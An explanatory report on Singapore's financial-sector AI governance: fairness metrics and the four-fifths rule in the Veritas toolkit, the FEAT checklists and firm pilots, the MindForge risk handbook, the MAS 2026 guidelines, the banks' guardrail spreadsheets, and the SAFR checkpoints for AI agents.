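Chhun and colleagues, in their discussion paper for the French supervisor, sort fairness metrics into three families. Independence requires equal approval rates. Separation requires equal error rates among people who turn out the same way, which covers both repayers and defaulters. Sufficiency requires a decision to be equally reliable for each group, so that approved applicants repay equally often and rejected ones would default equally often. When groups repay at different rates, no ordinary model can satisfy any two of the three. (There are two extreme exceptions.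 A model that predicted perfectly would satisfy separation and sufficiency, and a lottery would satisfy independence and separation.)

In one example, two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 are creditworthy in the first group and 50 in the second. If the bank approves 60% of each group, it refuses 20 creditworthy people in the first and lends to 10 people in the second who will default. Sufficiency requires that people who get the same decision be equally likely to repay, whichever group they are in. Under that standard, the bank refuses 4 of the 80 creditworthy people in the first group and 12 of the 50 in the second.

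### Where the 80% came from

The 80% threshold is the American four-fifths rule for hiring, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Enforcement staff can use this as a simple signal for when to look more closely.

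The rule later spread to other fields, including finance, and into software. *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018) gives the "80% rule" as its example of a fairness test in Aequitas, a University of Chicago auditing library. The AI Verify Foundation adapted its three questions from Aequitas.

Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for treating a 20% difference as the line between fair and unfair in every setting. They point out that the test rarely flags a difference when approval rates are very high. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 77% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.81 and the lender passes, although it refuses people in the second group more than four times as often. When rates are very low, the test can flag very small differences. A marketing campaign that contacts 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 0.75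 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

The consortium also applied the threshold to a different kind of metric. In the Veritas insurance case study, which Swiss Re and Accenture led, a hypothetical life insurer used AI to decide which existing customers could buy cover with simplified medical checks. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* explains that the insurer would accept a difference of up to 20% between groups, based on the four-fifths rule. The insurer applied that tolerance to the ratio of the groups' false-negative rates. A group's false-negative rate is the share of its eligible customers whom the system wrongly passed over.

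Whether a bank passes the four-fifths test can depend on whether it compares correct approvals or wrongful refusals. In the invented loan example, the bank approves 90% of repayers in group A and 85% in group B, a ratio of 0.94, which passes. It therefore wrongly refuses 10% of repayers in group A and 15% in group B, a ratio of 0.67, which fails, though the gap is five points either way. Wrongful refusals are arguably closer to what a customer cares about, but the American agencies didn't choose the four-fifths threshold with error rates in mind.

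Small samples are another problem. The 95% confidence interval for that five-point gap runs from just below zero to about ten points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gap in selection rates has an interval of about 14 to 26 points and is almost certainly real. Chhun and colleagues want banks to report such an interval for every metric and to state the smallest gap they could have detected with their data. They also warn about testing many groups at once. A bank that tests a perfectly fair model on 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

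Meanwhile, American regulators have backed away from the idea behind the rule. Chhun and colleagues report that an executive order of April 2025 led federal agencies, including the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to stop using "disparate impact", the doctrine under which a neutral policy can count as discriminatory because of its effects. A bank in Singapore that copies the toolkit's example is using a threshold from American law to flag a kind of harm that American bank supervisors no longer look for.

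### Looking for causes and remedies

The next function after `evaluate` is `tradeoff`, which calculates how performance changes as fairness changes. In the earlier example, giving group B the same error rates as group A would lead the bank to approve 20 more people in group B, 12 of whom would repay. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 applicants whom the model classifies correctly, would rise from 88.2% to 88.6%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success with repayers and its success with defaulters, would fall from 88.1% to 87.5%. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on how the bank measures performance. The developers used balanced accuracy in the version 1.0 example and plain accuracy in the later one. Neither metric accounts for money gained or lost, and one default can wipe out the interest from several good loans.

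`feature_importance` leaves out the protected attributes one at a time. A bank could use it to check whether removing sex from the model makes decisions more or less fair. In its marketing case, the HSBC team found that removing nationality made decisions less fair. Removing an attribute may also change little. Chhun and colleagues consider removing attributes to make a model fair, an old approach called "fairness through unawareness", largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct a missing attribute from postcodes, phone types or spending habits.

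Despite its name, `root_cause` only estimates how much each variable contributes to the bias. If length of employment accounts for most of the gap between men and women, the bank knows where the model picks up the difference, but not why women in its records have shorter careers. The bank still has to decide whether employment history is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

`mitigate` offers three remedies, called "reweigh", "correlation" and "threshold":

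- **Reweigh** changes how much each past borrower counts in training. In the standard version of the method, the weight is (group's share of the data × outcome's share) ÷ share with both. Repayers are 72% of all applicants in the invented example, group B is 40%, and repayers in group B are 24%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.72 ÷ 0.24 = 1.2. Defaulters in group B get 0.7. After weighting, both groups appear to repay at 72%. This makes sense if past discrimination caused the original difference. If it didn't, the bank is teaching its model something false.
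- **Correlation** presumably weakens the link between the protected attribute and the other inputs, so that the model has less to reconstruct the attribute from. The documentation gives only the name.
- **Threshold** leaves the model alone and changes the score that applicants need, if necessary with a different cut-off for each group.

Swiss Re's hypothetical insurer used the last of these. Its system passed on ethnicity but failed on gender, with men at a disadvantage to women with similar risk. Gender-specific thresholds brought the ratio back within the limit, but they also mean that a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions. Chhun and colleagues list this as a legal and ethical difficulty with such corrections. They add that a strong correction for gender can make a model less fair by age, so the analyst should run `evaluate` again on every attribute afterwards.

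`explain` deals with transparency rather than fairness. It shows which inputs matter most across all customers and how the model's output changes with a single input, such as a credit limit. It can also break down the decision for one customer. That breakdown could help a bank meet FEAT principle 13, under which customers can ask how their data affected a decision, though someone would have to explain the chart in a letter to the customer.

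Finally, `compile` runs any functions that the analyst skipped and saves all the results in one file. Version 1.0 had only `evaluate`, `tradeoff`, `feature_importance` and `compile`. The developers added the search for causes, the remedies and the explanations later.

### Choosing a metric in finance

Under the Veritas method, the bank staff responsible for a system are supposed to record why they chose a metric. Automatic selection makes it easy to skip that step or to write the reasons afterwards. In July 2026, Chhun and colleagues published a way for financial firms to reason through the choice. Their paper is open to consultation and isn't the French supervisor's official position.

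They first ask whether the law requires equal outcomes between groups, and conclude that French and European law currently doesn't in finance. In 2011 the EU's top court ruled that insurers may not use gender to set premiums or benefits. This restricts only the inputs to a pricing model, so average premiums for men and women can still differ if, for example, men drive more powerful cars.

The firm then looks at how much the groups differ in risk. If the difference is substantial, the paper advises using separation or sufficiency rather than selection-rate parity. The choice between those two depends on why the groups differ. Sufficiency preserves differences in risk that the firm legitimately wants to take into account. Separation may be better if the difference mostly reflects past discrimination or structural inequality, because it limits the effect on creditworthy people. This advice is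 sensible, but the data rarely establish why the groups differ. Lower repayment in group B could come from lower wages, which could come from discrimination by employers, and a bank has no obvious way to determine how much of that is its responsibility.

The last consideration is which mistake is worse. A cautious lender that mainly wants approved borrowers to repay would lean towards sufficiency, while one that mainly wants to avoid rejecting creditworthy people would lean towards separation. European consumer-credit rules treat unaffordable loans as the main danger, but the EU's AI Act is more concerned with people who are wrongly denied credit.

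Chhun and colleagues want the board to set the general policy and business lines to adapt it to each product, rather than leaving these decisions to data scientists alone, as often happens. The French banks and insurers that took part in the supervisor's 2025 workshops had done relatively little work on fairness, found it complex, and wanted the authorities to clarify the rules.

Others would fix more of the answer in advance. *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures* (Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues, 2023) argues that auditors struggle to reach consistent judgements without criteria for each field of application. For small personal loans, it proposes regular checks with conditional demographic parity, which compares approval rates among applicants who are alike on factors judged legitimate, such as income. People can still disagree about which factors are legitimate. If a bank compares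 only people with equally long careers, it will miss a disadvantage to parents who took time off. Still, a group of lenders could probably agree on a list of factors for one type of loan, which would give assessors more to check a bank against than an automatic setting does.

### People and harms outside the data

Equal opportunity is hard to measure in practice because a bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank in the invented example knows how its 670 approved loans turned out, but the figures of 480 and 240 repayers include guesses about the 330 applicants it rejected. The example assumes that 36 of the 180 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid. If the true number were 90, the approval rate among group B's repayers would be 69% instead of 85%, and the ratio to group A would fall from 0.94 to 0.77, so the model would fail the test it had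 passed.

Reject inference methods estimate the missing outcomes, with mixed success according to Chhun and colleagues. A bank can avoid this estimation by testing a new model only on people an older model approved, but the test then leaves out everyone the older model wrongly refused. Selection-rate parity remains popular despite its faults, partly because it needs no repayment data.

Data on group membership is often missing too. Most of the firms in the French workshops recorded only gender, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance policies, so they couldn't have measured a gap between ethnic groups. The AI Act allows firms to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, though EU lawmakers are reconsidering that provision.

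Where the data exist, firms usually check one attribute at a time. A model can treat men and women equally overall and still put women under 25 at a serious disadvantage. The toolkit's example lists sex and marital status as separate attributes, so an analyst would have to define young women as a group to check how the model treats them. The data also leave out people who never applied. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme case of an insurer that accepts only men and whose prices could therefore pass any test of fairness between the sexes.

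The standard metrics also ignore how much harm each refusal causes. McCalman's approach, which starts from harms and benefits, was meant to address this weakness. Version 2 lets users add their own metrics, so a bank could weight refusals by their consequences, but it would have to work out the weights itself.

Language models don't fit the toolkit well, because there is no single true outcome to compare a chatbot's answer with, and customers rarely state which group they belong to. If a bank uses a language model as one step in a lending decision, it can still apply the toolkit's metrics to the final approvals. Tests of the model's text came later, with the MindForge project.

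### From toolkit to plug-in

When the consortium published its methods in 2022, MAS was already working with Singapore's media and data protection regulators to include the toolkit in their testing framework for trustworthy AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. The AI Verify Foundation later launched the resulting AI Verify plug-in with MAS and the AI testing company Resaro. The plug-in is for traditional machine learning.

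With the plug-in, a bank still calculates its results in the Veritas Toolkit. A conversion function then rewrites the results file in AI Verify's format, and the bank uploads it to the platform. Banks can convert files from older versions the same way. The platform combines technical results with written checks of how the firm manages the system. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, AI Verify's own framework has 85 testable criteria across 11 checklists, and the platform also includes checklists from Veritas. Templates turn the results and checks into a report.

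This helps a bank that would otherwise file its fairness results separately from its other AI tests, and it makes the Veritas code easier for companies outside finance to find. But the developers describe their changes as being for compatibility, and the analyst still has to supply the groups, outcomes and settings. The sample command for the plug-in on PyPI sets the fairness metric to "auto" and the threshold to 80.

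## Veritas checklists for ethics, accountability and transparency, and their trial in firms

Fairness is the part of FEAT best suited to a formula. The other ten principles cover ethics, accountability and transparency. Calculations on past loans cannot show whether a bank's board knows about its AI or whether a rejected customer has anywhere to complain. The Veritas consortium addressed these principles in five white papers, which MAS released in February 2022 alongside version one of the toolkit. The papers contain a FEAT checklist for the whole system development process, a revised fairness method, a method for ethics and accountability, a method for transparency, and a set of case studies.

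The consortium had 27 members by then, but small teams again did most of the work. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2022) listed them:

| Method | Who developed it | Where they applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (revised) | Swiss Re, Accenture | Life insurance underwriting |
| Ethics and accountability | UOB, AXA, Accenture | Customer marketing, insurance fraud detection |
| Transparency | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Credit scoring, customer marketing |

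The consultancy Accenture was also on the toolkit team, so it was on three of the four teams. Truera sold software for explaining and monitoring models. Each team tried out its own method, which is a weak test of whether another firm could follow it.

### Documents and behaviour

A firm can check a principle in two quite different ways. A documentary check establishes that something exists on file, such as a policy, a signed approval or the minutes of a committee. A behavioural check looks at what an AI system does, or what the people around it do. A bank can pass one and fail the other: it might have a well-drafted appeals policy and a phone line that nobody answers. For four of the FEAT principles, the checks might look like this:

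| Principle | Documentary check | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|
| 6: ethical standards at least as high as for human decisions | The code of ethics covers AI | Give the same cases to staff and to the model, and compare their mistakes |
| 7: internal approval | A signed approval form | Look for live systems that nobody approved |
| 10: appeals and reviews | A published appeals procedure | Time a sample of appeals and count how many succeed |
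| 13: explanations on request | A template letter | Change the input that the letter blames and see whether the decision changes |

The AI Verify platform, which now includes the Veritas checklists, gives an idea of the usual balance between technical tests and documents. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist*, users of AI Verify's own framework mark each criterion "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and "yes" means that the firm has implemented it and has documentary evidence. The Foundation explains elsewhere that the platform's technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. Those three principles account for 18 of the 85 criteria. The other 67, including all eight on accountability, depend on documents. Some of those documents may record tests that the firm ran elsewhere, such as a simulated security attack, but the platform doesn't run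 tests for these criteria.

The Veritas checklists also rely on what the user writes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas Process checklists* instructs users to pick a type of checklist, fill in details for each criterion and save the result, which they can reuse in several reports. Reuse makes sense for an answer about the firm's ethics policy but is riskier for an answer about one system's customers, which may be wrong for the next system or out of date a year later.

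Documentary checks are still useful. They require few resources, a second person can repeat them, and someone whose name is on an approval form has a reason to read what they are signing. But they are much less useful as evidence that customers are treated decently.

### The checklist across a system's life

The FEAT checklist follows the order in which a firm builds an AI system. Baldassarre (2023), who was a lead data scientist at Swiss Re, describes the fairness part in *Responsible AI trade-offs in Insurance*. The firm first needs some foundational practices and standards that apply to all its systems. For each system, staff then answer questions at four stages: defining the context and design, preparing the data, building and validating the model, and deploying and monitoring it. The firm can answer all or some of the 13 questions specific to fairness, depending on the risk. Another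 four questions apply to every FEAT area, so a firm can presumably describe a system's purpose once and use the answer throughout.

Principle 3, which covers regular reviews to minimise unintentional bias, shows what this order adds. At the data stage, staff examine the data for bias. In one of Baldassarre's examples, a bank counts the women in its car-loan records, finds too few, and gives their records more weight. At the design stage, before there are any data to count, a written question might catch a related problem that no fairness metric would detect. For example, an insurer that plans to sell a new product only online may exclude customers who are less comfortable with computers, and can remedy this by offering another channel.

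The new order has a drawback. In the first version of the method, owners measured how a system disadvantaged different groups (Part C) before justifying its use of personal attributes (Part D). In the life-cycle version, they write the justification first, during data preparation, which is the natural time to decide whether to include nationality in a model. But the HSBC marketing team needed a working model to justify using nationality, because they did it by showing what happened when they removed it. A team that follows the new order therefore has to revisit its justification later. Baldassarre's diagram includes a feedback loop, but a team facing a launch deadline may well skip it.

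### Measuring ethics and accountability

MAS said that the ethics and accountability method would allow "quantifiable measurement of ethical practices", in addition to the qualitative practices that firms already had. This claim is more modest than it sounds, because practices are things the firm does, such as training staff or reviewing complaints. A bank could find that 95% of its data scientists have taken an ethics course without learning much about how its AI treats anyone.

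Some of these principles can be tested more rigorously. In insurance fraud detection, principle 6 requires asking whether the model treats claimants at least as well as human investigators would. An insurer could accept its own code of ethics as evidence, or it could have the model and the investigators assess the same claims. Suppose 500 of those claims later turn out to be honest, and that the investigators flagged 20 of them as suspicious while the model flagged 30. The model wrongly flagged 6% of the honest claims and the investigators 4%, so the model falls short on this measure, even if it also catches more fraud.

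The comparison covers only part of what people mean by ethical standards. It would not show that a model had searched data no investigator would have thought it decent to look at. It also leaves out how the 30 people are treated afterwards, such as whether they get a polite phone call or wait six months for their money.

Accountability is harder to measure, because most of it concerns the firm and not the model. For principle 7, a signed form or a set of minutes shows who approved the system and whether they had the authority to do so. To learn whether the approval involved real scrutiny, an assessor would have to look at the committee's record. A committee that has approved 60 systems out of 60 may have excellent developers, or it may not be reading the submissions closely. An assessor could also compare the firm's approvals with a list of the systems that are actually running. Both checks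 are easy and need no mathematics, but the assessor needs enough standing to tell senior managers that their approval process doesn't work.

In 2020 MAS promised a mathematical way to validate AI systems against all four areas of FEAT, but the software has never covered all four. In June 2023 MAS said that version 2.0 of the toolkit included methods for ethics, accountability and transparency as well as fairness. On PyPI, however, the developers describe the current package as a tool for "fairness & transparency assessment". The seven principles on ethics and accountability, half of the total, are still assessed through written answers.

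### How much explanation, and for whom

The transparency method helps a firm decide whether, and how much, it needs to explain a model's predictions to people inside and outside the firm. Baldassarre also divides transparency into internal and external. Internal transparency is for the firm's staff and its regulator. It includes model cards, which are short descriptions of a system's scope, use and training data, and techniques for working out why a model made a decision. External transparency is for the people the decisions affect, who get a general notice that the firm uses AI, as in principle 12, and an explanation of their own case, as in principles 13 and 14. External transparency depends on internal transparency, since a bank can't tell a customer why it refused a loan if its own staff don't know.

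Baldassarre worries that explaining more can leak intellectual property and make a system easier to game. The risk of gaming varies a great deal between uses. If an insurer tells a claimant exactly which pattern triggered a fraud alert, future fraudsters can learn what to avoid. But a loan applicant who learns that high credit-card debt led to the refusal, and then pays some of it off, becomes less likely to default.

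A template letter would satisfy a documentary check of principle 13, which covers explaining individual decisions. A firm could give a fuller answer with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In Baldassarre's example, an insurer rejects an application from Andrea, who could get cover by lowering the sum insured by $1,000 or by taking an emergency driving course.

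Baldassarre sets five conditions for such advice. It has to work, so telling Andrea to lower the sum by $50 fails if the model would still reject her. She has to be able to follow it, so it can't require her to be five years older. It should involve the smallest change that works, not require many changes at once, and not reveal another customer's data.

The insurer can test the first of these conditions by editing Andrea's application and running the model again. This makes transparency the only area outside fairness where a firm can readily check its written claims against the model's behaviour. Other conditions need human judgement, because running the model can't show whether Andrea has the time or money for a driving course. The advice can also become outdated if the insurer retrains its model before she reapplies, so she may take the course and still be rejected.

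### Life insurance underwriting

The consortium's work on underwriting produced Swiss Re's hypothetical life insurer, which used AI to choose existing customers for simplified medical checks. Underwriters assess how risky a person is to insure and set the terms, traditionally using guides based on actuarial analysis, medical journals and their own experience. According to Baldassarre, 63% of existing customers were eligible for simplified or guaranteed cover with no increase in price.

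The data were synthetic to protect privacy, but Swiss Re could draw on its experience helping insurers launch similar systems across South-East Asia. Four of those models were in production.

The model's error rates stayed within the insurer's 20% tolerance for ethnicity but not for gender, so the insurer set separate cut-off scores for men and women. Baldassarre adds that this lowered the model's balanced accuracy slightly, but not below the required minimum.

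In a made-up example of such a repair, the model misses 15% of eligible men and 11% of eligible women, a ratio of 0.73. If the insurer lowers the cut-off for men until the model misses only 13% of them, the ratio rises to 0.85 and the model passes. The lower cut-off will also let through some men who should have had full medical checks, and the insurer will pay for those mistakes in later claims.

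This check tested the model's behaviour and gave a clear result, and the team acted on the failure. The potential harm was fairly low, however. An eligible customer whom the model misses can presumably still apply in the ordinary way, with more forms and a medical examination, so the harm is mostly inconvenience. The documentary part was even easier because the hypothetical insurer's fairness standards had already gone through its internal approval process, so no real committee had to debate whether 20% was the right tolerance or how much accuracy to give up.

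Swiss Re finished its trial with questions for regulators. Privacy rules encourage firms to hold as little personal data as possible, but a firm can't compare ethnic groups without recording ethnicity. Swiss Re was also unsure how fairness requirements for AI related to those for other decisions, and how to assess fairness across borders. In 2023, it assessed the same case for transparency. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2023) reported that this assessment had produced lessons about the value of transparency to customers and insurers, but gave no measurements.

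Google contributed another case in 2023, applying the FEAT methods to the system that detects fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India. This is probably the closest the consortium came to publishing an assessment of a live product. Google is a technology firm, and the customers were outside Singapore.

### Seven firms try the method

By June 2023, when MAS announced version 2.0 of the toolkit, the consortium had grown to 31 members. Seven of them had piloted the Veritas method within their own governance: the banks BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB, and the insurer Singlife. A white paper set out what they learned. The pilots were a better test than the earlier case studies because most of these firms had to fit the method into governance arrangements that already covered many systems and several countries.

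MAS picked out three lessons. Firms need a consistent framework for responsible AI that works across countries, should match governance to the risk of each use, and need to train AI staff in responsible practice. These lessons suggest what the firms found hard. An international bank doesn't want to run different questionnaires in Singapore and London. It also can't put every system through a full assessment, and Baldassarre describes a trade-off between how complete an assessment is and whether people adopt it. The lesson on training suggests that too few people could answer the questions well.

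All three lessons concern the organisation of the work. MAS's summary doesn't mention any of the seven firms finding a system unfair, or changing or withdrawing one as a result. The advice to scale assessments to risk wasn't new, since the method's designers had recommended it in 2021. The pilots seem to have confirmed that a large firm could fit the method into its work, but they didn't show whether it made any difference to customers.

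Swiss Re, which was not one of the seven, is a more concrete example of fitting in. It said in 2022 that it was integrating the FEAT method into its data governance. Since 2019 its data scientists had reviewed one another's projects at an early stage, in the middle and before deployment. Baldassarre lists seven points for these reviews. Six cover the quality of the model (fitness for purpose, performance metrics, data quality, assumptions, code and testing), and the seventh is "responsible use of data & models". Data scientists who already defend their projects this way will probably find it easy to add a few fairness questions, but those questions could get little time in the review.

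Swiss Re warned that fairness assessments "incur additional costs, which ultimately get passed onto consumers", and argued that low-risk systems should therefore be assessed less thoroughly. Baldassarre lists several costs: spending on people and tools, training, extra procedure, and the difficulty of getting colleagues to change how they work. Neither gives a figure, and MAS gave none for the seven pilots. Without figures, it is difficult to judge whether a small insurer could afford the full method, or whether a large bank that uses a shortened version is being sensible or just saving money.

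### Signs of use since 2023

There is little public evidence that firms have used Veritas in their everyday work. In 2023 MAS said the consortium would focus on training and on getting more firms to adopt the method. It had also worked with IBM and SAS to build the toolkit into their software, so a bank could be running Veritas calculations through a supplier without anyone outside knowing.

Safety CLI's *Veritastool*, a page from a company that scans software packages for security flaws, lists the changes in each release of the software. Version 2.0.1 corrected the formulas for three fairness metrics, so a firm that had filed results for those metrics from version 2.0 would have needed to run them again. Version 2.0.2 fixed problems raised on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, which suggests that somebody was at least trying the software. It was still the latest version of the original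 package in 2025.

Development then moved to the AI Verify version. The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* describes that version's launch event, where a product manager from Resaro showed that set-up, which used to take 15 minutes, now took less than two. The improvement is welcome, but a 15-minute set-up is unlikely to have kept banks from assessing their systems. Finding the right people to answer the questions, and getting them to agree on what is fair, surely takes much longer.

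No firm or public body appears to have published how many systems have gone through a Veritas assessment, or how many failed. The consortium's membership rose from 25 in 2020 to 31 in 2023, but a member can help write a method without ever applying it to a product. MAS, which reviewed AI use at selected banks in 2024, is much better placed than anyone else outside the firms to find out how many systems have been assessed.

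## The MindForge handbook and Singapore's 2026 guidelines on AI risk

In mid-2023, as the Veritas consortium was finishing its software, MAS launched another industry project, MindForge. It began with generative AI, which the Veritas toolkit handles badly. The first members included DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citi, HSBC and Google Cloud, according to FF News, a financial technology news site.

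The members started by listing the risks. They published a summary in November 2023 and a full white paper in May 2024, in which they sorted 40 risks into seven dimensions: accountability and governance, monitoring and stability, transparency and explainability, fairness and bias, legal and regulatory matters, ethics and impact, and cyber and data security. Four of these dimensions cover the FEAT subjects, and the other three are new.

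A list like this can prompt a bank to ask whether its chatbot might invent a fee or reveal another customer's balance, but the bank still has to decide how often these errors can happen before it switches the chatbot off.

Meanwhile, in 2024, MAS reviewed how major banks managed the risks of their AI models, and it published its observations that December. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS based its draft AI risk management guidelines on this review and on discussions with financial firms.

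### Two texts on one timetable

From 2025 MAS and the industry groups wrote in parallel:

| Date | MAS | Industry groups |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | MindForge members are drafting a handbook |
| November 2025 | Draft guidelines | Short MindForge handbook for executives |
| March 2026 | Still reviewing comments on the draft | Full MindForge handbook and case studies; the banking association's handbook on guardrails |
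| July 2026 | Publishes a framework for AI agents jointly with firms | Firms contribute the framework's case studies |
| October 2026 | Final guidelines | |

By June 2025, the handbook draft was far enough along for IMAS, Singapore's investment managers' association, to include it in its *Project MindForge Phase 2 Q2 Virtual Webinar*. MAS published its draft guidelines five months later. Since MAS also led MindForge, each side presumably knew roughly what the other was writing.

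One advantage of this arrangement is that firms trying to write instructions for an unworkable expectation will discover the problem before MAS makes the expectation final. The arrangement also gave the firms unusual influence, because by the time MAS settled its wording, a consortium of 24 companies and other partners had already published a long account of how to carry out the draft.

In Singapore, the guidelines carry more legal force than stand-alone principles such as FEAT, and they apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, a law firm's summary of the draft, describes them as generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

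### The handbook's four parts

The MindForge toolkit consists of three documents. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, gives their lengths as 26 pages for the executive handbook, 173 for the operational handbook and 23 for the case studies. The operational handbook has four parts, which follow the four areas of the draft guidelines. The final guidelines have the same four areas:

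| Part of the handbook | What it covers | Section of the final guidelines | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and oversight | Who in the firm oversees AI, and how | 3 | October 2027 |
| AI risk management | Finding the firm's AI uses, listing them and rating their risk | 4 | October 2027 |
| AI life-cycle management | Controls on each AI use from design onwards | 5 | October 2028 |
| Enablers | Skills, knowledge and infrastructure | 6 | October 2028 |

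Tan (2026) gives the dates in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, describes what is due each year.

The four parts contain 17 "considerations", which the law firm Linklaters lists in full. Nine of them cover the life of a single AI use, from design, data selection and testing to launch and later changes. The considerations are nearly as broad as the guidelines. For example, one is to conduct "thorough testing and review" before deployment, and a bank could argue at length about what counts as thorough. Each consideration has more detailed "practices" under it, which are actions a firm can take or adapt.

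### Rating one AI use

Risk materiality ratings show how an expectation changes from one document to the next. Under the draft guidelines, as Hogan Lovells describes them, a firm should rate each AI use by factors such as impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is what happens to the firm, its customers and others if the system fails. Complexity depends on the technology, the application and the data. Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. The banks in MAS's 2024 review already used much the same three factors, so MAS was partly recommending the industry's existing practice.

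A bank still has to combine the factors into one rating. Suppose it scores each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and compares a simple formula that refuses loans automatically with a generative AI assistant that suggests code to programmers:

| | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Average of all three | Highest score | Average without complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 3 |
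| Coding assistant | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 1 |

If the bank takes the highest score, both systems get the strictest treatment. If it leaves out complexity, they end up at opposite ends of the scale. The bank's choice of rule therefore affects the treatment about as much as its assessment of the systems does.

The matching consideration in the handbook ties the rating to controls in proportion to the risk and to reviews before and after deployment, so the rating determines how much work to do. DBS, one of the four firms in the case studies, needs ratings that do this. According to the IMAS webinar notice, the bank has more than 370 AI use cases and over 1,500 models, far too many for senior managers to examine one by one.

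According to Yeo, DBS checks each proposed use against legal and security requirements, ethical considerations and controls on deployment. It also assesses the use for materiality and tracks every model in a central repository. DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* describes a taskforce from several departments that evaluates generative AI pilots, and more senior clearance for generative AI than for other uses.

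The case study's example is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that DBS built for its programmers. Its safeguards include human oversight, strict data controls and a phased launch. Another bank can copy these safeguards, but they don't show what rating CodeBuddy received or what rating would have stopped it. The other bank would also have to decide what counts as the impact of a coding assistant. CodeBuddy only makes suggestions, but a bad one that a programmer misses could end up in the payments system.

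Counting human oversight as part of the rating has a weakness, because a bank can lower a system's reliance score by adding a reviewer, even one who approves an output every 12 seconds. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, makes this harder by asking for a rating of the risk before any safeguards. The Singapore approach better reflects how systems work in practice, but it depends on somebody checking that the reviewer does reject some outputs.

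### Models a bank cannot open

Most banks buy their generative AI from a few technology companies, which rarely disclose their training data. MAS, like its Canadian counterpart, holds that buying a model doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility for using it.

The draft guidelines required a firm to make sure that its controls on third-party AI were adequate for the materiality of each use, and to consider how open the supplier was about key risks. Where the supplier disclosed too little, the draft called for "compensatory testing", in which the firm tests the AI from the outside because it can't inspect how it works internally.

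The handbook splits this expectation into two considerations. The first covers the bank's relationship with the supplier, through procurement, vendor assessment and contracts. The second covers the extra AI-specific risks the product brings when the bank adopts it for a particular use. The split makes sense because a reputable supplier's product can still be wrong for the job. For example, a language model that summarises meetings well may assess insurance claims poorly.

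Suppose a bank buys a chatbot to answer questions about accounts. It tests the chatbot on 500 realistic questions and finds no seriously wrong answers. At the 95% level, this result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% (three divided by the number of questions). If the chatbot handles 100,000 questions a month, up to about 600 answers a month could still be seriously wrong. The result also no longer applies once the supplier changes the model, so the bank needs to know about changes and run the test again.

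A contract can cover part of this by requiring the supplier to announce updates. ASIFMA (2026), the securities industry association, told MAS that suppliers often change their products without notice, which makes it hard for firms to assess the effects. Its members also asked MAS how to tell when a supplier's disclosures are inadequate, and what that means for open-source models. These are fair questions, because a bank that cannot tell what the supplier left out will struggle to design tests to make up for it.

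CodeBuddy is a less useful example here than it was for materiality, because DBS built it in-house and controls more of the system than the buyer of a finished product would. The consortium also included companies with a commercial interest in how much banks ask suppliers to disclose. According to Rajah & Tann, a law firm, the technology and consulting partners in MindForge's second phase were Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Three of these sell AI models or access to them, so they know well what a supplier can disclose.

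### A spreadsheet of guardrails

Four days after the MindForge toolkit appeared, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes guardrails as guidelines and processes set up in advance as a safety net. The association's handbook covers the safeguards on a particular generative AI system, while MindForge covers how a firm should manage all of its AI.

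The association's data management committee started with what its members had already built. It looked at more than 30 uses of generative AI, which fell into seven common categories, then identified the most prevalent risks and matched guardrails to them. A bank chooses guardrails based on what its system does and how risky the system is. An accompanying Excel file describes each guardrail, shows where in the system's life cycle to apply it, and lists specific controls that could implement it. Two case studies, on summarising documents and generating code, show how to choose guardrails in practice.

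Of all the Singapore documents, this is probably the easiest for an engineer to use. For example, suppose the risk is that a system summarising loan applications will misstate an applicant's income. A guardrail might be to check figures before anyone relies on them, and the control could be a program that compares every number in the summary with the original document. The bank can then test the control by planting 50 wrong figures. If the program catches 46, the bank knows the program misses about 8%.

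But a bank can also enter "number check: yes" in the spreadsheet without testing how well the control works. Working upwards from existing uses has a similar limit, because the committee could only draw on systems that banks had chosen to build. The method is good at finding common problems but may miss those of a new kind of system.

### Checking agents before they act

AI agents are a new kind of system in this sense because they can move money, whereas a summariser produces text for a person to read. In July 2026 MAS, financial firms and financial technology companies published a white paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes SAFR as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out.

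Model risk management usually works more slowly than this. If an agent makes hundreds of payments an hour, a monthly report on its mistakes comes too late. Under SAFR, the firm compares each proposed action with the agent's mandate and the firm's policies and risk limits.

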